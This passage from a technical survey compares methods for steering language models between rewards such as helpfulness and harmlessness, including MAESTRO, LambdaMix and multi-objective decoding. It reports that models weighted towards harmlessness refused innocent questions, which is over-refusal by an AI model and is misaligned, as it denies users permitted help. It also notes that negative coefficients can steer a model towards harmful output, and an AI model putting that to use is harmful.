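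Suppose a risky question has two possible responses. A full answer scores 8 on helpfulness and 2 on harmlessness, and a refusal scores 1 and 9. With weights of 0.8 on helpfulness and 0.2 on harmlessness, the total reward is 6.8 for the full answer and 2.6 for the refusal. With the weights swapped, the totals are 3.2 and 7.4. Training therefore makes the full answer more likely when the input gives helpfulness the larger weight, and the refusal more likely when it gives harmlessness the larger weight.

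A model can also ignore the reward coefficients. Training then has the same effect as using the average coefficients, which usually weight two rewards equally. Lee and colleagues show that the KL penalty also becomes too strong, because each reward counts half as much as it would for an expert while the penalty stays the same. Lowering the penalty improved their results, which suggests that their model used the coefficients only partly. But the lower penalty also let the model move farther from its starting point, so the test doesn't isolate the cause.

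### Asking for a score or stating a priority

The simplest way to give a model the preference is to write it in the prompt. The prompt can contain a target score, such as 7 for helpfulness, or relative priorities, such as 80% helpfulness and 20% harmlessness.

SteerLM (2023) and Rewards-in-Context (RiC, 2024) express preferences as target scores. The developer scores existing responses, writes each response's scores into its prompt, and fine-tunes the model to reproduce the response. RiC adds rounds in which the model generates new responses and trains on the best of them. Neither method needs reinforcement learning, but choosing which scores to request requires knowing each reward's range. RiC uses these ranges to convert a user's coefficients into target scores.

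If the rewards conflict, a user who knows their ranges can still request a combination of scores that is impossible or needlessly low. Suppose the best attainable scores for completeness and accuracy are (8, 2), (6, 6) and (2, 8). Each reward can reach 8 on its own, but no response can score (8, 8). A response can score (5, 4), but the user would be better off with (6, 6), and supervised training trains the model only to match the request.

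Relative priorities avoid both problems, since any set of coefficients is a valid request and a higher score always increases the reward. But the user can't tell what scores to expect, so a target works better for someone who needs an answer of at most 100 words.

*Robust Multi-Objective Preference Alignment with Online DPO* (Gupta, Sullivan and colleagues, 2025) describes MO-ODPO, a method that states the weight of each reward in a short text before the prompt. The model writes two responses, and MO-ODPO scores both on every reward and labels the one with the higher weighted sum as preferred. DPO then trains the model on the pair. The labels depend on how much each reward varies, so the researchers first scaled all rewards to roughly between 0 and 1. DPO also ignores how far apart the two sums are. If one response beats the other on both rewards, no weights can change the label, so the model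 learns nothing from that pair about following the weights.

MO-ODPO was tested on PaLM 2 XS, a Google model, using helpfulness and harmlessness rewards for chat and two quality rewards for summaries. Its Pareto front dominated those of rewarded soups, RiC and a prompt-conditioned model trained with ordinary reinforcement learning. It did not dominate the front produced by interpolating between two DPO experts, because interpolation reached the highest score on each single reward, though it did worse at trade-offs between the two rewards. With Gemini 1.0 Ultra as the judge, MO-ODPO also beat every other method, by 3% to 15%.

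MOC, the method of He and colleagues, uses a user's coefficients both as weights on the rewards and as targets for them. It maximises the weighted sum of the rewards and adds a penalty when the mean squared error between the average rewards and the coefficients exceeds a threshold. For a user with coefficients (0.5, 0.5), this penalty is lowest when both rewards average 0.5. If one averages 2, the penalty pushes it down, although most users would presumably want more of it. He and colleagues argue that higher rewards are not always better when the goal is control. This argument is reasonable for a quality like humour but hard to accept for accuracy.

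At every step, MOC balances the weighted sum against the penalty by finding the mixture of their two gradients with the smallest length. A small step along this mixture improves both goals unless the mixture is zero, in which case no small step improves both. Doing this with the gradients of a 7-billion-parameter model would take too much computation, so MOC minimises an upper bound on the length that it can calculate from the advantages. This made it possible to train the model on a single A6000 GPU.

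The researchers measured control with Kendall's tau, which is 1 when the results are in the same order as the coefficients. MOC scored 1.00 on both pairs of rewards, RiC scored 0.78 and 0.91, and rewarded soups scored 1.00 and 0.96. Tau measures only order, so a model whose answers barely change can still score 1. MOC had a larger advantage over rewarded soups in hypervolume, scoring 10.2 against 8.9 on the harmlessness and helpfulness pair.

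### Setting the preference in the parameters

The coefficients can also change the network's parameters. Conditional Language Policy (CLP, 2024) keeps a separate copy of some parameters for each reward and averages the copies according to μ. Rewarded soups also average parameters, but only after training, whereas CLP trains the copies together on the mixtures that users will later request. CLP can also include the coefficients in the prompt, and Gupta and colleagues note that combining prompt conditioning with parameter averaging can make the model easier to control.

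Panacea (2024) puts the coefficients inside a single adapter. It writes the change to each layer's parameters as a sum of simple components, each with its own strength:

$$\Delta W = \sum_j s_j\, u_j v_j^\top + c \sum_i \mu_i\, a_i b_i^\top.$$

Training sets the vectors, the strengths $s_j$ and the scale $c$. The first sum is the same for all users. The second sum has one component for each reward, and the user's coefficient for that reward sets the component's strength.

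Gupta and colleagues prefer stating the preference in the prompt, partly because this makes it easier to serve many users. Everyone can then share the same parameters, whereas CLP has to build a new mixture of parameters for each set of coefficients. Small adapters reduce this overhead but do not eliminate it.

Direct comparisons of the two approaches are scarce. Liu, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Risk-Conditioned Fine-Tuning of Large Language Models*, found that setting parameters gave more reliable control than text. Their result is only indirect evidence about coefficients on rewards, because their users choose how cautious the model should be. At a risk level of 0.1, for example, training optimises the average reward of the worst 10% of responses. The risk level has a nonlinear effect, so they trained a small network to convert it into mixing coefficients.

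| Method | What the user's request becomes | Where it enters | Training | Main requirement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SteerLM | Target scores | Prompt | Supervised | Known range of each score |
| RiC | Target scores | Prompt | Supervised, with selected new responses | Known range of each reward |
| MO-ODPO | Coefficients | Prompt | DPO on new pairs | Rewards on a common scale |
| MOC | Coefficients that are also targets | Prompt | PPO with a penalty | Rewards comparable with the coefficients |
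| CLP | Coefficients | Parameters, optionally also prompt | Weighted sum | Some separate parameters per reward |
| Panacea | Coefficients | Adapter | Weighted sum | A special type of adapter |

### Which coefficients to train on

The distribution $p$ affects what a conditioned model learns because it determines which coefficients the model receives during training. Most of this research uses the Dirichlet distribution, which has one positive parameter per reward. With two rewards and equal parameters, values above 1 favour balanced coefficients, values below 1 favour extreme ones, and a value of 1 makes all coefficients equally likely.

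| Dirichlet parameters | First coefficient between 0.4 and 0.6 | First coefficient below 0.1 or above 0.9 |
|---|---|---|
| (0.5, 0.5) | 13% | 41% |
| (1, 1) | 20% | 20% |
| (5, 5) | 47% | 0.2% |

Gupta and colleagues found that a poor choice can ruin control over the model, and that the right choice depends on the rewards. For helpfulness and harmlessness, low values produced a model that could be helpful or harmless but nothing in between. For summaries, high values made nearly all responses cluster around one point on the front. Lee and colleagues similarly found that, of the three distributions in the table, (5, 5) worked best for harmlessness and helpfulness but worst for humour and helpfulness.

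Even if the coefficients drawn in training cover every preference a user might state, the model can serve some users badly, because training maximises an average. Suppose 90% of the drawn coefficients are easy and give a weighted sum of 5, while the other 10% are hard and give 3. A change that adds 1 in the easy cases and subtracts 1 in the hard ones raises the average by 0.8, so training favours it, even though the worst-served users drop from 3 to 2.

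### MAESTRO: training on the preferences with the lowest returns

Lee and colleagues' method, MAESTRO, changes the distribution during training. The input starts with the preference in plain words, for example "Be 80% harmless, 20% helpful." A longer instruction follows, with a description of each quality and a direction to favour those with higher percentages. Without this description, the model covered less of the front near the extremes.

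The training objective is

$$\max_\theta\; \min_{a}\; \mathbb{E}_{\mu \sim \mathrm{Dir}(a)}\Big[\sum_i \mu_i\, R_i(\theta,\mu)\Big],$$

where $a$ contains the Dirichlet parameters. The model tries to raise the average weighted sum, and an adversary changes $a$ to lower it. The adversary isn't another network. For two rewards it is just a rule for updating two numbers.

The adversary chooses a distribution over coefficients, which spreads training over a neighbourhood of difficult preferences. If it chose only the single worst set of coefficients, training would work on one preference at a time and jump abruptly whenever a different one became the worst. MAESTRO keeps each of the distribution's parameters between 0.001 and 100, so the distribution can become narrow but never shrinks to a point.

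Each round begins with eight prompts and eight sets of coefficients from the current distribution. The model answers, and MAESTRO converts each reward into a smoothed rank from 0 to 1 within the batch, so that a reward with large numbers doesn't dominate. Let $S_j$ be the weighted sum of these ranks for response $j$ and $\bar S$ the batch average. The update is

$$g_i = \frac{1}{8}\sum_{j=1}^{8} (S_j - \bar S)\big(\log \mu_{j,i} - \psi(a_i) + \psi(\textstyle\sum_k a_k)\big), \qquad a_i \leftarrow a_i\, e^{-\eta g_i}.$$

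The second bracket is the rate at which the log probability of drawing $\mu_j$ increases with $a_i$. Here ψ is the digamma function, the derivative of the logarithm of the gamma function. If responses tend to score low when the coefficient on reward $i$ is high, $g_i$ is negative and $a_i$ grows.

For example, if $a = (1, 1)$, the second bracket equals $\log \mu_{j,i} + 1$. A response with coefficients (0.9, 0.1) that scored 0.3 below average contributes −0.27 to the first gradient and 0.39 to the second. If those were the batch averages, η = 0.1 would change $a$ to (1.03, 0.96), and the average coefficient on the first reward would rise from 0.50 to 0.52. MAESTRO then draws coefficients for 64 new prompts from the updated distribution and trains the model on them with PPO, using the original rewards instead of the ranks.

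Lee and colleagues describe the update as a heuristic because the ranks depend on which other responses are in the batch. Replacing the ranks with rewards scaled to a known range made little difference to the results, so the main benefit of ranks is that they can be used without knowing the reward ranges.

More basically, a low return doesn't necessarily mean poor training. If the best attainable responses score (10, 2) and (2, 10), even a perfect model can get a weighted sum of only 6 with equal coefficients, compared with 10 when all the weight is on one reward. The adversary would keep choosing balanced coefficients even though the model couldn't improve there. In the experiments, returns were far lower for balanced preferences, and the adversary concentrated on them. Comparing the model's return with that of a model trained for each preference would be better, but would require training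 all those models.

Still, MAESTRO matched or beat all three fixed distributions on both pairs of chat rewards, including the pair for which sampling mostly from the centre worked worst. So its advantage can't come just from favouring balanced coefficients.

### How MAESTRO compares with other methods

The base model in these experiments was LLaMA-2-7B, a 2023 model far weaker than current ones. Responses had at most 128 tokens. The table gives averages over five runs on chat prompts from BeaverTails, a safety dataset, and on Reddit posts for summarisation. The "worst" columns give the lowest weighted return among the eleven sets of coefficients tested.

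| Method | Harmless / helpful: hypervolume | Worst | Humorous / helpful: hypervolume | Worst | Summary / faithful: hypervolume | Worst |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rewarded soups | 8.79 | 0.29 | 5.54 | 0.35 | 0.92 | −0.27 |
| Bone soups | 9.48 | 0.41 | 6.98 | 0.67 | 1.47 | −0.18 |
| RiC | 6.60 | 0.02 | 4.55 | −0.05 | 1.32 | −0.24 |
| Panacea | 7.72 | 0.32 | 4.46 | 0.20 | 0.79 | −0.62 |
| MAESTRO | 10.59 | 0.76 | 8.87 | 1.08 | 1.48 | −0.28 |

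MAESTRO is clearly ahead on the chat rewards, and its lead is largest for the worst-served preferences, as intended. Its Pareto front also matches or exceeds the one from training a separate model for each set of coefficients. On summaries, its lead over bone soups is much smaller than the variation between runs, and three of the other methods do better on the worst-served preference.

Some competing methods were tested at a disadvantage. Lee and colleagues ran bone soups without its extrapolation step because the released code tuned it on data that overlapped with the training set. They also had to write their own version of Panacea. Their version of MO-ODPO gave almost the same answers for all coefficients, even after four epochs. They attribute this to their setting, since the original work trained a larger model for longer and updated all its parameters.

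The researchers also scored the existing responses with reward models that no method had used in training. MAESTRO stayed ahead, but RiC's front fell far inside the others. RiC learns to produce text that gets a specific score from a particular reward model, so it probably depends more on that model's quirks than a method that only tries to raise the score does.

This test also exposed a fault that affected every method. On another set of chat prompts, models with a high coefficient on harmlessness refused innocent questions, such as one about the health benefits of yoghurt. The training reward model gave these refusals high scores, while the new one penalised them. The conditioned models had followed the coefficient correctly, but the harmlessness reward it weighted was wrong.

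The two rewards in the summarisation experiment had little trade-off between them. One scored a summary's overall quality, and the other scored whether it added anything the post didn't say. To measure the conflict, Lee and colleagues scored responses from the model before reward training and counted how often both rewards ranked a pair the same way. The rewards agreed on 44% of pairs, close to the 50% expected by chance, compared with 26% for harmlessness and helpfulness. With a different reward for summary quality, MAESTRO gave nearly identical responses for all coefficients, and even separately trained models differed only slightly. A short front may therefore be due to the rewards rather than a failure of the method.

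### What the training costs

Lee and colleagues measured the training time for harmlessness and helpfulness on one type of GPU, an A100.

| Method | GPU hours |
|---|---|
| One model for each of 11 sets of coefficients | 101.94 |
| Panacea | 20.37 |
| RiC | 20.12 |
| Bone soups | at least 18.78 |
| Rewarded soups | 18.53 |
| MAESTRO | 8.95 |

These figures mostly reflect the number of runs. Dividing 101.94 by eleven models and 18.53 by two experts gives about 9.3 hours per run in both cases, so MAESTRO takes about as long as one ordinary run. Its advantage over rewarded soups would grow with more rewards, although its one run may have to cover many more combinations.

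A conditioned model is harder to extend to a new reward than a set of experts, unless it can follow a new instruction without more training. Lee and colleagues tested whether it can by asking a model trained on harmlessness and helpfulness to be humorous and helpful. The model covered most of a front, and its scores spanned a range four to five times as wide as the range before reward training. The result is promising, but only humour was new, because the model had already been trained on helpfulness.

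### LambdaMix: adapters trained together

Karouzos and Aletras (2026), in *Steerable Multi-Objective Group-Relative Preference Optimization with Jointly Trained Low-Rank Adapters*, put the preference in the parameters. Their method, LambdaMix, adds one adapter per reward to a frozen model. For coefficients λ, the parameters of each adapted layer are

$$W(\lambda) = W_0 + \frac{\alpha}{r}\sum_{t} \lambda_t\, B_t A_t.$$

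$W_0$ contains the frozen parameters, $A_t$ and $B_t$ are the two small matrices of adapter $t$, $r$ is the adapter's rank, and α is a fixed scale. Rewarded soups with adapters use the same kind of average. In LambdaMix, however, the mixture generates the training responses, and its coefficients also multiply the rewards, so λ = μ throughout training.

Each adapter learns from all the rewards, but the formula multiplies its gradient by $\lambda_t$, so it learns most from updates in which its own reward has a high coefficient. Unlike separately trained experts, the adapters also learn to work in combination.

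LambdaMix trains with GRPO on groups of eight responses and standardises each reward separately, as GDPO does. It starts with equal coefficients and gradually includes more extreme ones. By the 75th of 500 updates, it cycles mainly through both extremes and the centre, along with one random preference. Unlike MAESTRO, it doesn't adjust this schedule to the model's results.

The researchers used two measures to test whether the coefficients change the answers, with eleven settings from (0, 1) to (1, 0). *Span* is the difference between a reward's highest and lowest average scores across the settings. A *reversal* is a step from one setting to the next that raises a reward's coefficient but lowers its average score. A model that ignores the coefficients would have about five reversals in the ten steps for each reward by chance.

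The table gives the results for Qwen3.5-9B on helpfulness and harmlessness. The routing method, hierarchical mixture of experts (HoE), trains an expert for each reward and then a router that determines how to combine them.

| Method | Hypervolume | Helpfulness span | Harmlessness span | Reversals (helpful / harmless) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LambdaMix | 0.874 | 1.931 | 1.982 | 1 / 0 |
| Prompt conditioning | 0.776 | 0.300 | 0.379 | 3 / 2 |
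| MOC | 0.710 | 0.190 | 0.152 | 6 / 4 |
| Panacea | 0.691 | 0.156 | 0.121 | 5 / 5 |
| Parameter interpolation | 0.743 | 0.510 | 0.726 | 3 / 1 |
| Routing (HoE) | 0.760 | 0.823 | 0.740 | 5 / 3 |

LambdaMix gives by far the most control. Panacea and MOC have about as many reversals as a model that ignores its input, although MOC's ordering was perfect in its original paper. Karouzos and Aletras had to adapt both methods to GRPO, which may have hurt their performance.

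A model can achieve a wide span by giving terrible answers at some settings, so a wide span isn't valuable in itself. On maths problems with extra instructions, such as a word limit, routing gave Qwen3.6-27B an accuracy span of 0.77, compared with 0.48 for LambdaMix. But routing's extra range was at low accuracy, and LambdaMix had the higher hypervolume. With LambdaMix, raising the coefficient on accuracy from 0 to 1 increased the share of correct answers from 47% to 95% and reduced compliance with the extra instructions from 98% to 75%.

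Routing did better than LambdaMix on Olmo 3 7B, an open model from a different family. Its hypervolume was 0.784 against 0.763 for helpfulness and harmlessness, and 0.558 against 0.529 for maths. It also had wider spans on both tasks. But routing needed three training stages and 96,000 generated responses, whereas LambdaMix needed one run and 32,000 responses. Training a separate model for each of five balances took 160,000 responses.

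Reversals are counted from scores averaged over all test prompts, so the score for a single answer can still move the wrong way. For a question about manipulative marketing, raising the coefficient on helpfulness from 0 to 0.5 lowered the harmlessness score from 10.6 to 5.8, but raising the coefficient to 1 increased the score to 7.8.

### Where the improvement comes from

Karouzos and Aletras ran three more versions of LambdaMix on Qwen3.5-9B. The first varied only the adapter mixture during training and kept the reward coefficients equal. The second varied only the coefficients. The third kept both fixed. All versions used the same eleven mixtures in testing.

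| What varied in training | Hypervolume | Helpfulness span | Harmlessness span |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mixture and rewards | 0.874 | 1.931 | 1.982 |
| Mixture only | 0.814 | 0.116 | 0.108 |
| Rewards only | 0.796 | 0.138 | 0.175 |
| Neither | 0.820 | 0.117 | 0.169 |

Control almost disappears unless the reward coefficients and the model's mixture vary together during training. Nothing pushes the mixtures to behave differently when the model always trains for an equal balance of rewards. If only the reward coefficients vary, the model has no information about which ones apply to a given response.

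More surprisingly, the version in the last row, which was trained without a varying preference, had a higher hypervolume than every competing method in the previous comparison, including prompt conditioning at 0.776. So nearly half of LambdaMix's lead over prompt conditioning does not come from following preferences. It may come from having two adapters instead of one, which doubles the number of trained parameters, or from the way LambdaMix initialises them. The wider span, however, clearly comes from the joint training.

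Standardising each reward separately raised the hypervolume for helpfulness and harmlessness on all four models tested, but for maths on only two.

### Keeping the wording and removing personal clues

In the third task, the models rewrote synthetic forum comments that contained clues about their authors, such as age or occupation. The first of two rewards was the ROUGE-1 F-score, which measures word overlap between the rewritten and original comments, so it favoured keeping the original wording. The second reward gave a point if Qwen3-8B found no evidence of the author's attributes in the rewritten comment.

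ROUGE-1 suits this purpose better than it suits summarisation, because the goal is to keep the same words. A good rewrite would change the few words that reveal something and leave the rest, but ROUGE-1 penalises deleting "nurse" as much as deleting "the", even if "nurse" is the only clue.

On Qwen3.5-9B, LambdaMix had the best hypervolume without separate standardisation, 0.438 against 0.429 for routing. With standardisation, its hypervolume fell to 0.386, below both routing and ordinary interpolation. The test set had only 111 comments, so these differences are quite uncertain. LambdaMix's span on the second reward was 0.117, or 13 comments, while the largest span among the four other conditioned models was two comments.

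The protection was also limited. One of the better settings on the larger Qwen3.6-27B had a ROUGE-1 score of 0.94, but the evaluator found only 46% of the comments free of evidence of the author's attributes. The evaluator, Qwen3-8B, also supplied the training reward, so even this figure could partly reflect the trained model learning what Qwen3-8B overlooks. Karouzos and Aletras say that the scores don't establish protection against someone trying to infer personal details.

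### The disagreement about prompts

Lee and colleagues got the best results by writing the preference in the prompt, while Karouzos and Aletras found that this gave little control. In both studies, though, prompt conditioning beat Panacea for helpfulness and harmlessness in most comparisons. Neither study tested the other's method, and their prompt-conditioned models differed in many ways.

| | MAESTRO | Prompt conditioning in the LambdaMix study |
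|---|---|---|
| Base model | LLaMA-2-7B | Three Qwen models and Olmo 3 7B |
| Wording | Percentages at the start, with a description of each quality | Decimals at the end, with labels such as "pku_helpfulness" |
| Adapter rank | 64 | 8 |
| Learning rate | 0.00001 | 0.000001 |
| Algorithm | PPO with a separate value estimate for each reward | GRPO with separately standardised rewards |
| Longest response | 128 tokens | 512 or 1,024 tokens |

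The wording probably explains part of the difference, since MAESTRO lost coverage without its descriptions. The lower learning rate may matter more. From the first useful update, a model with a conditioned adapter mixture has different parameters for different preferences, but a prompt-conditioned model first has to learn to change its answer based on a few digits in its input. Gupta and colleagues found that MO-ODPO learned this slowly. Its responses to different coefficients were still similar after one epoch, and the differences grew considerably with more training.

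The effectiveness of prompt conditioning may also depend on the base model. In the LambdaMix study, its harmlessness span was 0.15 on Qwen3-4B, 0.38 on Qwen3.5-9B and 1.21 on Qwen3.6-27B. Larger models may be better at using numbers in a prompt, although these three also belong to different generations. LambdaMix's own span on Qwen3.6-27B was 1.68, and its advantage over prompt conditioning was much smaller there than on Qwen3.5-9B.

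A fair test would use the same base model and the same number of adapter parameters for both methods, and tune the learning rate separately for each. It should also include a model that uses both the adapter mixture and the text, since the two can be combined.

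## Combining models or reward scores while text is generated

Parameter interpolation and conditioning both fix a single network before generation starts. A developer can instead keep the experts separate and combine their next-token probabilities at every step. This takes more computation per token, but a simple formula gives the exact way to combine ideal experts, and parameter interpolation has no comparable formula.

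### Why the probabilities multiply

With a KL penalty of strength β, the best possible expert for reward $R_i$ is proportional to $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}\exp(R_i/\beta)$, where $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}$ is the starting model. Taking logarithms recovers the reward from the expert:

$$R_i(x,y) = \beta \log\frac{\pi_i(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)} + c_i(x).$$

The term $c_i(x)$ depends on the prompt but not on the response, so it drops out when the probabilities are normalised. The best model for the weighted sum $\sum_i \mu_i R_i$ is therefore

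$$\pi_\mu \;\propto\; \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}\exp\Big(\tfrac{1}{\beta}\sum_i \mu_i R_i\Big) \;\propto\; \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}\prod_i\Big(\frac{\pi_i}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}}\Big)^{\mu_i} = \prod_i \pi_i^{\mu_i}.$$

The starting model cancels in the last step because the coefficients sum to 1. The optimum for a weighted sum of the rewards is the normalised product of the experts, each raised to the power of its coefficient. The coefficients on the models equal those on the rewards (λ = μ), so no search over validation data is necessary.

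The identity requires all the experts to have the same starting model and the same β. If expert $i$ has its own penalty $\beta_i$, its exponent becomes $\mu_i\beta_i/\beta$, and the starting model's exponent is set so that all the exponents sum to 1.

### Multi-objective decoding

Shi, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Decoding-Time Language Model Alignment with Multiple Objectives*, turned this identity into a method called multi-objective decoding (MOD). At each step, every expert receives the prompt and the text so far, and MOD picks the token with the highest product. In practice, it multiplies each expert's logits (the raw scores that a network converts into probabilities) by that expert's coefficient and adds the results.

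Suppose two experts have equal coefficients and there are three possible next tokens.

| Token | Expert 1 | Expert 2 | Average of the two | Product rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 0.60 | 0.01 | 0.305 | 0.14 |
| Second | 0.01 | 0.60 | 0.305 | 0.14 |
| Shared | 0.39 | 0.39 | 0.39 | 0.72 |

For each of the first two tokens, the product rule takes the square root of 0.60 × 0.01, which is 0.077. For the shared token, it gives 0.39. Dividing these three values by their total of 0.545 gives the last column. Averaging is equivalent to sampling from an expert chosen at random for this token, so it often produces a word that has almost no probability under the other expert. The product rule favours words that are reasonably likely under both experts.

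MOD always picks the most probable token, so averaging would have led to the same choice here. But if both experts gave the shared token a probability of 0.30 and each gave 0.69 to a different token, averaging would rank those two tokens first, at 0.35 each. The product rule would still rank the shared token first, at 0.64.

The identity holds for whole responses, so applying it token by token is only an approximation. Suppose both experts start an answer with "Yes" 60% of the time and "No" 40% of the time. After "No", they both stop. After "Yes", the first expert gives a long explanation 99% of the time and the second gives a short one 99% of the time. For whole responses, the product is 0.06 for each of the two "Yes" answers and 0.40 for "No", so the best compromise starts with "Yes" only 23% of the time. The token rule starts with "Yes" 60% of the time because the experts agree on the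 first word and the rule doesn't account for their later disagreement. Shi and colleagues acknowledge that working at the token level may lower performance.

### Why the penalty has to keep every response possible

The same derivation works for other penalties. If training penalises the average of $f(\pi/\pi_{\mathrm{ref}})$ under the starting model, the combined model satisfies

$$f'\Big(\frac{\pi_\mu}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}}\Big) = \sum_i \mu_i\, f'\Big(\frac{\pi_i}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}}\Big) + \text{a constant for the prompt}.$$

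Choosing $f(z) = z\log z$ gives the KL penalty and the product rule. The function $f$ must be smooth and strongly convex, and also a barrier, which roughly means that it stops training from ruling out any response completely.

Shi and colleagues show why with an example that has no KL penalty. Response A scores 1 on the first reward and −1 on the second, and response B does the reverse. Of the other two responses, one scores 0.5 on both and the other scores 0 on both. The first expert always gives A and the second always gives B, so it is impossible to tell from their probabilities which of the other two responses is the better compromise. With a KL penalty, each expert would give the better compromise a somewhat higher probability.

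The χ² divergence helps against over-optimisation, but it is not a barrier function, and Shi and colleagues advise against using it for experts that a developer plans to combine.

### Experts that fall short of the optimum

Real experts never reach the optimum that the identity assumes. Their product is still the exact optimum for some weighted sum of rewards, but those are the rewards implied by the experts' probabilities, $\beta\log(\pi_i/\pi_{\mathrm{ref}})$, rather than the ones the developer used in training.

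An under-trained expert therefore has too little influence. If training moved its log probabilities only half as far as it should have, a coefficient of 0.5 acts like 0.25. If the other expert is fully trained and also has a coefficient of 0.5, the two are effectively weighted one to two instead of equally, as the user requested.

An over-optimised expert can make flawed answers far too likely, but taking a product of experts reduces this effect. If one expert has made a padded answer 10,000 times as likely as it was originally, a coefficient of 0.5 reduces that factor to its square root, 100, and a second expert that avoids padding can cancel the rest. The product does not reduce a fault that all the experts share.

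Shi and colleagues also show that the combined model falls short of the optimum by at most $2e^{C}\mathcal{L}$. Here $\mathcal{L}$ is the largest gap, over all responses, between an expert's log probability and the ideal one, and $C$ limits the KL divergence from the starting model to both the actual and the ideal experts. With $C = 1$ and $\mathcal{L} = 0.1$, the bound is 0.54. But gaps in log probability add up over a response, so an error of 0.01 per token makes $\mathcal{L} = 3$ after 300 tokens, and the bound rises to 16. For answers of ordinary length, only experiments can show how well the method works.

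### How well MOD works

Shi and colleagues combined LLaMA-2 7B experts for helpfulness, harmlessness and humour, and found that MOD beat parameter interpolation on every pair of rewards. With all three rewards weighted equally, MOD's overall reward was 12.8% higher than interpolation's. Training on the weighted sum balanced harmlessness and humour better than MOD did. MOD's advantage over interpolation is not well established, since the two performed about equally in the bone soups tests.

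A clearer advantage is that the experts don't need the same architecture. Shi and colleagues combined a 7-billion-parameter model tuned for code with two 13-billion-parameter models, one tuned for safety and one for general quality. The parameters of these three models can't be averaged because the models differ in size. The table lists their coefficients in the order code, safety, general quality.

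| Model | Reasoning | Maths | Toxicity (lower is better) | Coding |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Code model | 49.1 | 33 | 5 | 41.7 |
| Safety model | 48.3 | 45.5 | 0 | 26.2 |
| Quality model | 49.4 | 49.5 | 1.1 | 27.4 |
| MOD (0.33, 0.33, 0.34) | 55.7 | 48.5 | 0.01 | 22.0 |
| MOD (0.57, 0.10, 0.33) | 55.0 | 49 | 0.63 | 35.4 |
| MOD (0.75, 0.10, 0.15) | 53.0 | 44 | 0.58 | 45.1 |

All three mixtures score higher on reasoning than any single model, and the last also has the best coding score. The paper's headline gains of 7.9% to 33.3% compare that mixture with the code model alone, and the quality model still scores higher than the mixture on maths. The near-equal mixture is worse at coding than all three of its parts. Because the code model had only supervised fine-tuning, the identity gives no guarantee for these mixtures, and the best coefficients have to be found by trial and error.

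MOD also works with negative coefficients. With coefficients of 5 on a helpfulness expert and −4 on a harmlessness expert, the average harmlessness score fell from −8.3 to −14.9 and the answers stayed readable, whereas parameter interpolation just repeated one word. Anyone who can run an expert trained to be harmless can therefore also use it to make a model more harmful.

### Changing the KL penalty after training

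The same algebra can replace a search over β. Liu, Guo and colleagues (2024), in *Decoding-time Realignment of Language Models*, prove that, for ideal models, dividing the penalty by λ is equivalent to mixing the starting model with a single expert:

$$\pi_{\beta/\lambda} \;\propto\; \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}^{\,1-\lambda}\,\pi_{\beta}^{\,\lambda}.$$

Setting λ = 0 gives the starting model, λ = 1 the expert, and λ = 2 the model that training with half the penalty would have produced. DeRa mixes the logits of the starting model and the expert at every token, so it is an approximation for the same reason MOD is.

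They tested it on Reddit summaries with a T5-Large model trained at β = 0.1. They varied λ from 0.5 to 10, trained new models at the corresponding penalties, and used PaLM 2 as the judge. The two sets of models had similar win rates, even when λ was above 1. The results also suggested that the original penalty was too strong, and the retrained models confirmed this.

A very high λ has the usual effects of over-optimisation. In one task, a model had to turn a list of arguments for and against a policy into prose without adding anything. At λ = 0.011 it invented claims, and at λ = 2 it mostly avoided doing so. At λ = 5 it copied the arguments word for word and inserted stray characters. *DeRaDiff* (Manujith, Teoh et al., 2026) extended the method to image generators and found similar deterioration above λ = 1.

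DeRa doubles the time and memory needed to generate text. Liu and colleagues found that interpolating the two models' parameters avoids this but gives worse results. They suggest using DeRa to find a promising penalty and then training one model with it.

MOD and DeRa can also be combined. If the exponents on the experts sum to $s$ instead of 1, the starting model gets the exponent $1 - s$ and the effective penalty is $\beta/s$. The ratios between the experts' exponents then set the balance between rewards, and their sum sets how far the result is from the starting model.

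### Guiding a frozen model with small reward models

MOD needs a full-sized expert model for each reward. A less compute-intensive approach leaves the large model unchanged and adjusts its next-token probabilities with a small reward model. Ordinary reward models are poorly suited to this because they are trained to score complete answers and are unreliable on partial ones.

*GenARM* (2024) solves this with an autoregressive reward model, which is itself a language model. As *PARM* (2025) describes it, the reward of a response is the sum of the log probabilities that this model gives to the response's tokens:

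$$r(x,y) = \sum_t \log p_\theta(y_t \mid x, y_{<t}).$$

Training uses human or automatic comparisons and makes the preferred response more probable than the rejected one. Each token then has its own score, and no one has to label individual tokens. With several reward models $p_1, \dots, p_k$, the guided model chooses its next token from

$$\tilde\pi(y_t) \;\propto\; \pi_{\mathrm{base}}(y_t)\prod_i p_i(y_t)^{\mu_i/\beta},$$

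where every probability is conditional on the prompt and the text so far. This is another product rule, but the large model keeps an exponent of 1 and the small ones push it in the directions they have learned. In a comparison judged by GPT-4, *GenARM* clearly beat ARGS, which applies an ordinary reward model to partial answers, and slightly outperformed DPO.

GenARM has to run one reward model per preference, and models trained separately may push in conflicting directions. PARM trains a single reward model with an adapter much like Panacea's, which has one part that all preferences share and another that depends on μ. Xie, Ban and colleagues (2026), in *UniARM*, argue that these parts interfere with each other. Their reward model instead computes one set of shared features $h'$ and adjusts it for the user:

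$$\tilde h = (1 + \gamma)\odot h' + \eta.$$

Here ⊙ multiplies the vectors entry by entry. The network calculates the scaling vector γ and the shift η from descriptions of the preferences, mixed according to the coefficients. The adjustment can be merged into the reward model's parameters before generation, so it adds no time.

Xie and colleagues report that UniARM outperforms PARM on a safety task by 18.5% in hypervolume and 30.2% in mean inner product, which is the weighted sum of rewards averaged over the tested coefficients. Neither percentage means much, because the reward scales have no natural zero. When a small reward model guided a larger frozen model, the gains were 9.1% and 6.8%.

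### Treating the rewards as players in a game

Chen, Zhu and colleagues (2026) object in *Common-agency Games for Multi-Objective Test-Time Alignment* that adding up token scores ignores conflicts between rewards. Their method, CAGE, uses an economic model in which several parties pay one agent to act for them. Each reward is a player that can offer a payment for each of the 50 most likely next tokens, up to that token's score times the user's coefficient. The language model's probabilities shift towards tokens with high total payments, and a KL penalty of strength τ limits the shift. Each player maximises the token's expected value minus its own payment, and a solver recalculates the offers until they stop changing.

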